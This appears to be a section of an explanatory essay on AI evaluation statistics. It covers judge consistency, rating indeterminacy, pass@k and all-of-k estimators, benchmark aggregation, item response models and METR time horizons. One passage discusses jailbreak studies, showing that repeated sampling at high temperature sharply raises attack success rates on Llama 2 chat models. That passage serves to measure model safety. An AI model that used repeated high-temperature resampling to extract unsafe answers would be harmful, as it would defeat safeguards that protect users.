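A judge can also contradict itself. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how often this happens on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. She used 500 coding and mathematics prompts and kept the answers from both models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, fixed. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. She averaged the two verdicts to get a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini on each prompt, and a total score from 0 to 100.

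Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict. The instructions either described the task as coding assistance or didn't describe it. Of the eight resulting setups, she ran the default three times and the others twice, all on one day, at temperature 0 and with the same version of the model.

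| Change from the default setup | Change in total score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point between runs | 21.2% | n/a |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Verdict alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |

The last column subtracts the rate at which outcomes change when the same setup is rerun, averaged across the two setups. Without this step, most of the apparent effect of the coding description would be ordinary variation between runs.

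Rerunning the default setup barely changed the total because the changes in individual outcomes mostly canceled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. On a rerun, 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

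Asking for the verdict alone lowered the score mainly by producing more ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. That setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, far fewer than with the default, but this repeatability does not make the setup more accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often strongly favored the answer in a particular position.

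Yorke had almost no verdicts known to be correct for comparison, so her study measures how much the judge's decisions vary and cannot show which setup is best. She also chose two models that were nearly tied, which makes changes in the verdict more likely, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari found that four Gemini and Claude judges changed their verdicts less often at temperature 0. The rate ranged from 0.13% for the steadiest judge to between 5% and 10% for the least steady, but was about 40% on close calls.

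Whether this instability matters depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts. The total was steady enough to compare two models, but less so for ranking many. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring method, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs. Changing the judge adds more uncertainty. In Ayyagari's study, 12 of 15 expected orderings of models held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held across every judge. Averaging can't reduce the instability for someone who uses single verdicts to train a model or to flag responses for safety review.

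### When careful raters disagree

The TPR and FPR make sense only if each response has one correct verdict. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit by stating that human raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The assumption is often doubtful for judgments about safety. Suppose chatbot A tells a user what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. A careful rater might consider this useful safety information, a risk to someone who is suicidal, or either one depending on who asked.

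Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for this last case, in which a single rater finds more than one verdict reasonable. It can arise from missing context or a vague definition. Standard practice hides it by making raters choose one option. If 60% of raters choose "unsafe" and 40% choose "safe", they may hold firm and opposite views, or they may all think both answers are defensible. The percentages are the same in either case, so collecting more ratings of this kind would not show which is true.

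A model and a person may agree on which verdicts are reasonable but choose differently when forced to pick one. Counting the model as wrong in these cases can affect which judge an evaluator selects. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Judges selected by standard agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse at the intended job than judges selected by comparing all the options that raters found reasonable. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated how often people would have accepted a second option. The 31% is the worst case over a range of assumptions, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

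Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, or "tie" for comparisons, and telling raters to use it when more than one verdict is reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can select every option they find reasonable. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit. With only forced choices, comparing the full spread of ratings is better than reducing them to a majority vote.

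The person who uses the results can then decide how to count the doubtful cases. Suppose raters judge 100 responses from each system and find 5 of A's clearly unsafe and 9 doubtful, and 9 of B's clearly unsafe and 2 doubtful. A's unsafe rate is between 5% and 14%, and B's is between 9% and 11%. A looks safer if only the clear cases count, but B looks safer if the doubtful ones count too.

### Check the judge before using its marks

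With only 200 responses, the evaluator should have people read them all. If the test grows to 10,000 responses from each chatbot, a language model can do most of the marking, provided that the evaluator checks it:

1. Choose the judge, its instructions and the treatment of doubtful cases before seeing any scores, since the choice of judge could otherwise become a way to get a preferred result.
2. Draw a random sample of each chatbot's responses. Have at least two people label them independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote them or how the judge marked them. Include responses that the judge marked safe, because its misses are among them.
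3. Estimate the TPR and FPR separately for A and B, with intervals. If TPR − FPR is small for either chatbot, find a better judge or rely on the human labels. Otherwise, correct each score with that chatbot's own rates or use PPI++.
4. Run the judge again on the same responses without changing anything, then run at least one other reasonable judge or set of instructions, also twice.
5. Report the raw and corrected totals, the error rates, and the share of single responses whose mark changed between reruns and between judges.

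Step 3 can change the conclusion. Suppose the judge flags 8% of A's responses and 12% of B's:

| | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 8% | 8.8% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.06 | 12% | 7.1% |

If the error rates come from 1,000 labeled responses per chatbot, the evaluator cannot yet tell which chatbot is safer. The correction puts B ahead by 1.7 points, but the margin of error on that lead is almost 3 points. The raw marks alone would make A seem clearly safer, because chance could hardly explain a 4-point gap with 10,000 responses from each chatbot.

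## Combine attempts, items and benchmarks

Once the judge has marked every response, the evaluator has to combine the marks over repeated attempts at an item, over the items in a benchmark, and often over several benchmarks. Most evaluators average at each step, but other rules are possible, and each measures a different property of the system.

### Three rates from the same attempts

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, attempt the same set of programming tasks. Agent A solves each task with probability 0.2. Agent B always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others. With one attempt per task, both have an expected score of 0.2, so this score, called the one-shot rate, cannot be used to distinguish them.

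If each agent gets ten attempts at every task, we can compute two rates. The any-of-k rate is the share of items on which at least one of k attempts succeeds (coding benchmarks call it pass@k), and the all-of-k rate is the share on which all k succeed. Agent A fails all ten attempts with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so its any-of-10 rate is 0.89. Its all-of-10 rate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Agent B's any-of-10 and all-of-10 rates both equal its single-attempt success rate.

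| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any-of-10 rate | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| All-of-10 rate | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |

If pᵢ is the chance of success on item i, and the attempts at an item are independent, each rate is an average over items of a different quantity:

- One-shot: pᵢ
- Any-of-k: 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ
- All-of-k: pᵢᵏ

The one-shot rate depends only on the average of the pᵢ. The any-of-10 and all-of-10 rates also depend on how much the pᵢ differ from item to item. Of all systems with a one-shot rate of 0.2, A has the highest any-of-10 rate and the lowest all-of-10 rate, and B has the reverse.

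Raising the one-shot rate to the power k therefore does not give the all-of-k rate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on handling simulated customers of an online shop. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt. 0.61⁸ is about 2%, but the actual all-of-8 rate was about 25%, because GPT-4o could do some of the tasks nearly every time.

Recent models can differ almost as sharply as the two agents. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Two of the models had nearly the same one-shot rate:

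| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks with at least one success in 20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks with 20 successes in 20 | 45.6% | 13.4% |

Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt, failed 147 on every attempt, and had mixed results on only 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. Some of this variation may come from the test itself, since a language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors as failures, which hardly affects an any-of-20 rate but can greatly lower an all-of-20 rate. If 1% of attempts crashed, a model that otherwise never failed would pass all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks.

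### Match the rate to the use

The one-shot rate suits a user who asks once and acts on the answer. The any-of-k rate suits work where trying again is easy and someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded, as a programmer can by running tests. Yao and colleagues proposed the all-of-k rate for work such as customer service, where the same kind of request recurs and the company needs the agent to get it right every time.

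How much a user gains from repeated attempts depends heavily on being able to recognize a success. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an early OpenAI coding model on 164 programming problems. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and for 77.5% at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%. A user without tests would therefore get only a small part of the gain from 37.7% to 77.5%.

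*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the any-of-k rate describes repeated attempts by the current model, and neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after training. However, developers sometimes read a large gap between the one-shot and any-of-k rates as a sign that more training could help, since the model can already produce solutions that it doesn't produce consistently.

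In safety tests a "success" is usually an unsafe answer, and one may be enough to do harm. The any-of-k rate of unsafe answers equals 1 minus the all-of-k rate of safe ones. The choice of rate can reverse a comparison of chatbots A and B. Suppose A has a 10% chance of answering unsafely on each of 80 prompts and always answers the other 20 safely, while B always answers 12 of the 100 prompts unsafely and the rest safely. Their one-shot rates are 8% and 12%. If someone asks each question ten times, A gives at least one unsafe answer on 52% of the prompts and B still on 12%, so A is safer for people who ask once but B is safer against someone who keeps trying. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly says that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results for attacks that try to take control of AI agents.

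### Estimate the any-of-k rate

The simplest way to estimate an any-of-k rate is to make k attempts at each item and count the items with a success. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem, with n larger than k (they used n = 200 for k up to 100), and counted the successes, c. For each problem they then computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Averaging the result over problems gives the estimate. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate for that problem is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

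A more obvious method is to estimate the one-shot rate as c/n and put it into the formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which gives 0.67 in this example. This estimate is too low on average. The smallest case that shows why is two attempts at an item with a success probability of 0.5, where the true any-of-2 rate is 0.75.

| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Naive estimate | Chen and colleagues' estimate |
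|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The naive formula gives too low a result on average because its curve flattens as c/n rises, so an overestimate of c/n adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. The formula is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the pool of n and returning each one before the next draw, so it can count the same failure twice. The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues still found a little when n was more than five times k. A laboratory that makes more attempts can therefore report a better score for the same model.

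For the all-of-k rate, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the naive estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, is too high. Li and colleagues chose the naive estimate because the unbiased one is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The naive estimate gives Kimi-K3 an all-of-20 rate of 17.6%, though the model passed all 20 attempts on only 13.4% of the tasks. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the naive total and nothing to the unbiased one. Neither formula includes an error bar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that intervals for an any-of-16 rate stayed too narrow when many items came from a few sources.

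Both unbiased formulas assume that the attempts at an item are independent and have the same chance of success. Software can easily break this assumption. If a cache returned agent A's first answer ten times, A's any-of-10 and all-of-10 rates would both be 0.2, the same as B's. An agent that changes a database on its first attempt leaves a different task for its second, so Li and colleagues reset the database between attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that dependence between runs often makes the all-of-k rate differ from pᵏ, even on a single task.

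Some methods produce dependent attempts by design. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) draws all the attempts at a problem from one run of a search procedure, and notes that the estimator may then be slightly biased. A person's retries are not independent either. A programmer who reads the error message and rewrites the request will probably succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

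### When one method gets 392 chances

Researchers who compare jailbreaks usually report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is a share of prompts, not of attacks, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per prompt and often don't report how many.

Their main example is a published comparison of two methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to select the most promising one for the judge. For the second, they collected only one response. The first score is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses is unsafe, while the second is the rate for a single response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer, at least one of 392 responses will be unsafe 98% of the time. The difference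 in attempts could explain the whole gap, but finding out whether the second method is as good as the first would require testing both with the same number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone by sampling 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 unaltered prompts. The judge marked at least one response as a success on 83% of the prompts, compared with the 31% that Chu and colleagues had reported for single responses. The best of the 17 methods in their study reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%.

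The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. The 83% also doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because many of those prompts were harmless to begin with and repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will flag at least one of 50 safe responses about 39% of the time if its errors are independent. But the same problems affect the 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an any-of-k rate for a new method should show that it beats asking the plain question k times.

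The high temperature was important to the result. In another experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat gave 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Responses hardly vary at a low temperature, so most prompts succeed either almost always or almost never. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate on many prompts and lifted others from near zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but the any-of-49 rate rose because a small chance of success on each attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49.

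An invented case with ten prompts shows the size of the effect:

| | Two of the prompts | The other eight | One-shot rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High temperature | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Raising the temperature has made a system like agent B more like agent A. The one-shot rate doesn't always stay this flat; on the smaller 7B model, it rose more clearly with temperature. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in programming, where the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for one rate should not report the other rate from the same runs as the system's best.

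### A curve that no item follows

Averaging over items can also change the shape of a curve. If a model has probability p of solving an item, the chance that it is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. This falls exponentially, so doubling the number of attempts squares it. Yet researchers who plotted the average over many items, first for mathematics problems and then for harmful requests, found a power law:

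−log(average any-of-k rate) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

When the any-of-k rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of items still unsolved. Under a power law, doubling the attempts only divides that share by a fixed number, 2ᵇ.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. The simplest of their cases has items whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share unsolved after k attempts is then

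∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

| Attempts | Unsolved, for an item with p = 0.5 | Unsolved, average over all items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 0.01 |

Every item with p above zero follows an exponential curve, but the average follows a power law with b = 1. Easy items are solved early, so as k grows, the remaining unsolved items are increasingly those on which success is extremely rare. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of items near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only then.

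They checked this on existing data from small models that attempted 128 mathematics problems and from leading models of 2024 that received 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rates followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model complied with every request within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no large group of requests with success rates near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

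So the exponent b depends on the mix of items as well as the model. Adding easy problems to a benchmark leaves b unchanged, while adding enough nearly impossible ones lowers it. Even if the average failure rate halves each time the number of attempts doubles, no individual item follows that pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues turned their explanation into a forecasting method. It fits a distribution to the items' one-shot rates and calculates the rest of the curve from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line directly to the curve. The method is weakest for items on which every attempt has failed. Even after a thousand failures, a researcher cannot tell a one-in-a-million chance of success from no chance, so the forecast depends on the shape the researcher assumes for that part of the distribution. If some items are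 truly impossible, as most are for agent B, the any-of-k rate levels off below 1 and the power law eventually fails.

The hardest items can also determine which system scores higher. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives an example with three problems that one system solves with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first system solves 53% on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first almost always solves two of the problems but still rarely solves the third.

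### Average across benchmarks

Items within a benchmark share a scoring rule, but different benchmarks often share only the convention that higher is better. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the plain mean as the default in well-known collections of tests. It notes two common criticisms, that a few extreme scores can dominate the mean and that gains on different tests may not be comparable.

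The two usual alternatives are rescaling and average rank. Rescaling sets the lowest model on each benchmark to 0 and the highest to 1 before averaging. Average rank replaces each score with the model's place in the order, so lower is better. On these invented percentages, each of the three rules picks a different winner:

| Model | Coding | Science | Law | Mean score | Mean after rescaling | Average rank |
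|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 70 | 60 | **73.3** | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Y | 80 | 74 | 64 | 72.7 | **0.80** | 2.00 |
| Z | 40 | 75 | 65 | 60.0 | 0.67 | **1.67** |

The mean score assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every benchmark. X wins because the coding scores differ by up to 50 points and the others by at most 5, so coding largely decides the result even though all three benchmarks have equal weight.

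Rescaling assumes instead that the distance between the worst and best models tested counts equally on every benchmark, so 50 points in coding count as much as 5 in law. Y wins because it is close to the best on all three. But the units depend on which models are tested. Suppose we add a fourth model that scores 40 in coding and 25 in both science and law, about what guessing would earn on four-option questions. No other score has changed, yet X now beats Y by 0.925 to 0.918, because the new model's low scores widen the ranges for science and law. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at the score for guessing and a perfect score, but that adds the assumption that the distance from guessing to perfection means the same on an easy test as on a hard one.

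Average rank removes the units, but it counts every step in the order equally. A one-point lead in science counts as much as a ten-point lead in coding, and Z comes first even though it solves fewer than half as many coding tasks as X.

Like rescaling, average rank can reverse the order of two models when another model is added. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 older models on world history questions by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude in the overall ranking. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

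Comparing models two at a time avoids the problem, since a third model cannot affect whether X beats Y on most benchmarks. But the results can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found that, on formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 shows that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more models can meet all of these conditions at once: it always produces a consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it orders any two models only by how the separate rankings order those two, and it lets no single ranking dictate the result. The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may be more orderly. For example,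 majority comparisons cannot form a cycle if the models can be arranged in a line so that each ranking places models lower the further they are on either side of its top model. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU, and 1,426 of them (about 41%) fit this pattern in all 57 subjects.

The theorem does not apply to the mean score, because the mean uses the size of each lead as well as the order. Using the size, however, again raises the question of what a point is worth. Fitting a common scale of ability can also handle unequal units, but it makes its own assumptions. For a particular user, weighting the scores by actual use is often simpler, as in the earlier reweighting of the two chatbots' prompts. For a company whose requests are 70% coding, 20% science and 10% law, X scores 83, Y 77 and Z 50. A publisher with no coding work and equal amounts of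 science and law would choose Z, which beats Y by one point.

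## Convert scores into an ability or a time horizon

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the items as well as the ability of the system. To separate the two, an evaluator can fit a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty from all the marks. The evaluator can then compare systems that took different tests, and one well-known measure expresses ability in hours of human work. But the evaluator has to assume a specific relation between ability, difficulty and success, and the converted number can change a great deal if that relation is wrong.

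### The one-parameter item response model

Psychologists call these statistical models item response models. The simplest has one parameter for each item, its difficulty b. A system with ability θ passes the item with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

This is the Rasch model, which plain averaging also relies on. The chance of passing depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b. If they are equal, the system passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% if ability is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7.

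Suppose one system passes 80% of an easy set of questions and another passes 60% of a hard set. Their raw scores can't be compared, but several other systems have taken both sets, and their results show that the hard questions are 2 units harder. For simplicity, assume the questions within each set are equally difficult. Under the Rasch model, the first system's ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4 units, above the difficulty of the easy questions. The second system's ability is 0.4 units above the difficulty of the hard questions, and therefore 2.4 units above that of the easy ones. The model predicts that the second system would pass 92% of the easy set and the first only 35% of the hard set, although neither has taken the other's set.

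Those two predictions are only as good as the assumptions behind them:

1. There is one ability. A single number per system accounts for its successes on all the items.
2. The order of difficulty is the same for every system. If one system finds question 7 harder than question 12, so do all the others.
3. Answers are independent. Once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item or attempt says nothing about success on another.

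The second assumption is reasonable for schoolchildren who have followed the same curriculum, but less so for AI systems trained differently. If the second system had been trained on questions like those in the hard set, its 60% would partly reflect that training, and the estimate of 92% on the easy set could be far too high. An evaluator can test the assumption by hiding some of the results, fitting the statistical model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. When the third assumption fails, as with ten questions about the same passage, the error bar is usually too narrow.

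The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 2.4 is meaningful only relative to a stated reference point.

### Chatbot rankings

The same formula underlies the best-known rankings of chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such votes into strengths:

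P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Rankings based on head-to-head comparisons use the rival's strength in place of the item's difficulty. They usually set the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A chatbot with a 100-point lead over a rival should then win 64% of their comparisons.

Because each chatbot has only one strength, the odds must multiply along a chain. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds of A against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should win 69% of the time. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three chatbots get the same strength, so the model wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The ranking then depends on how often the site matches each pair. If it matched A with B far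 more often than the other two pairs, A would come first, C second and B last, even though most people who compared A with C preferred C.

Giving each chatbot a single strength also assumes that this strength applies to all voters and prompts. If programmers prefer A 70% of the time and everyone else prefers B 70% of the time, the leader depends on the share of votes cast by programmers. Votes also measure preference rather than accuracy, so if voters like long, friendly answers, a chatbot can gain strength by writing them. The ranking can be adjusted to remove the advantage of length, but this assumes voters were wrong to value the extra detail.

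### Ability measured in hours

The nonprofit METR avoids an arbitrary scale by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a person takes to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human completion time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent succeeds half the time.

To obtain it, METR builds tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no reliable time for a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

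P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes its slopes 1.44 times as large for the same curve.) This is the Rasch formula with log₂ h as the ability, log₂ t as the difficulty and a slope added. The important change is that METR assumes human time determines a task's difficulty, instead of estimating the difficulty from the results of AI systems.

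The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

p-horizon = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. For p = 0.8, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon lies 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below 10 hours, at about 2 hours. With a slope of 1, it lies 1.39 doublings below, at about 3.8 hours. Two agents with the same headline number can therefore differ considerably in what a user could safely hand over:

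| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 97% |
| 2.5 hours | 77% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 12% |

The further the chosen success rate is from 50%, the more the horizon depends on the assumed curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tests a different curve on computational mathematics problems. It assumes that a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake per unit of human time, so that success decays exponentially with task length, and finds moderate support for this. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, between the two logistic results. But the 99% horizon is 3 minutes on the logistic curve with slope 0.6, 9 minutes on the exponential curve and 25 minutes on the logistic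 curve with slope 1.

In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR explains why METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What a horizon refers to

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 10 hours. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone, but agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every 10-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest,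 which are the only tasks where repeated attempts would help.

The professionals METR timed for its time horizon had about five years of relevant experience on average but had never seen the project before, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

Finally, a time horizon is specific to a kind of task. Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of AI systems' poor visual perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. An average across such different tasks would describe hardly any of them accurately.

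### Near the ceiling of the task suite

A curve can locate the point of 50% success only if the test contains plenty of tasks on both sides of it. In early 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31; the other lengths are estimates.

AI models caught up with the new suite almost at once. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *i underestimated ai capabilities again* explains that the estimate is noisy because Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks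 with estimated lengths above 8 hours, leaving very few failures to show where its ability ends. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were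 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness casts doubt on the assumption of a single ability. A person who can finish a 12-hour programming job can usually also judge whether an experiment is worth running. If an AI model can do the first but not the second, adding judgment tasks to the suite would lower its time horizon even though the model hadn't changed. The size of the drop would depend on how many of these tasks METR added.

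### How much the fitted curve matters

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting procedure. The procedure included a penalty on steep slopes (a form of regularization) that was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. For a strong AI model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon. A curve that falls too gently through those results reaches 50% too late, so the estimated horizon is too long. The horizons of weak models, for which most tasks are longer than the horizon, tended to come out too short. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

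The mistake led Alexander Barry of METR to look for others, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He found that occasionally failing trivial tasks can add hours to an agent's 50% horizon. When he changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts nearly certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

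Barry also changed which tasks counted and allowed for errors in the human times. Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive case, because it was the closest to the edge of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as solved | about 9 h |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
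| Private tasks and the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out five public tasks about optimizing code, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Training on the public tasks could also have caused a fall, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry therefore thinks the fall shows how much a few tasks can matter.

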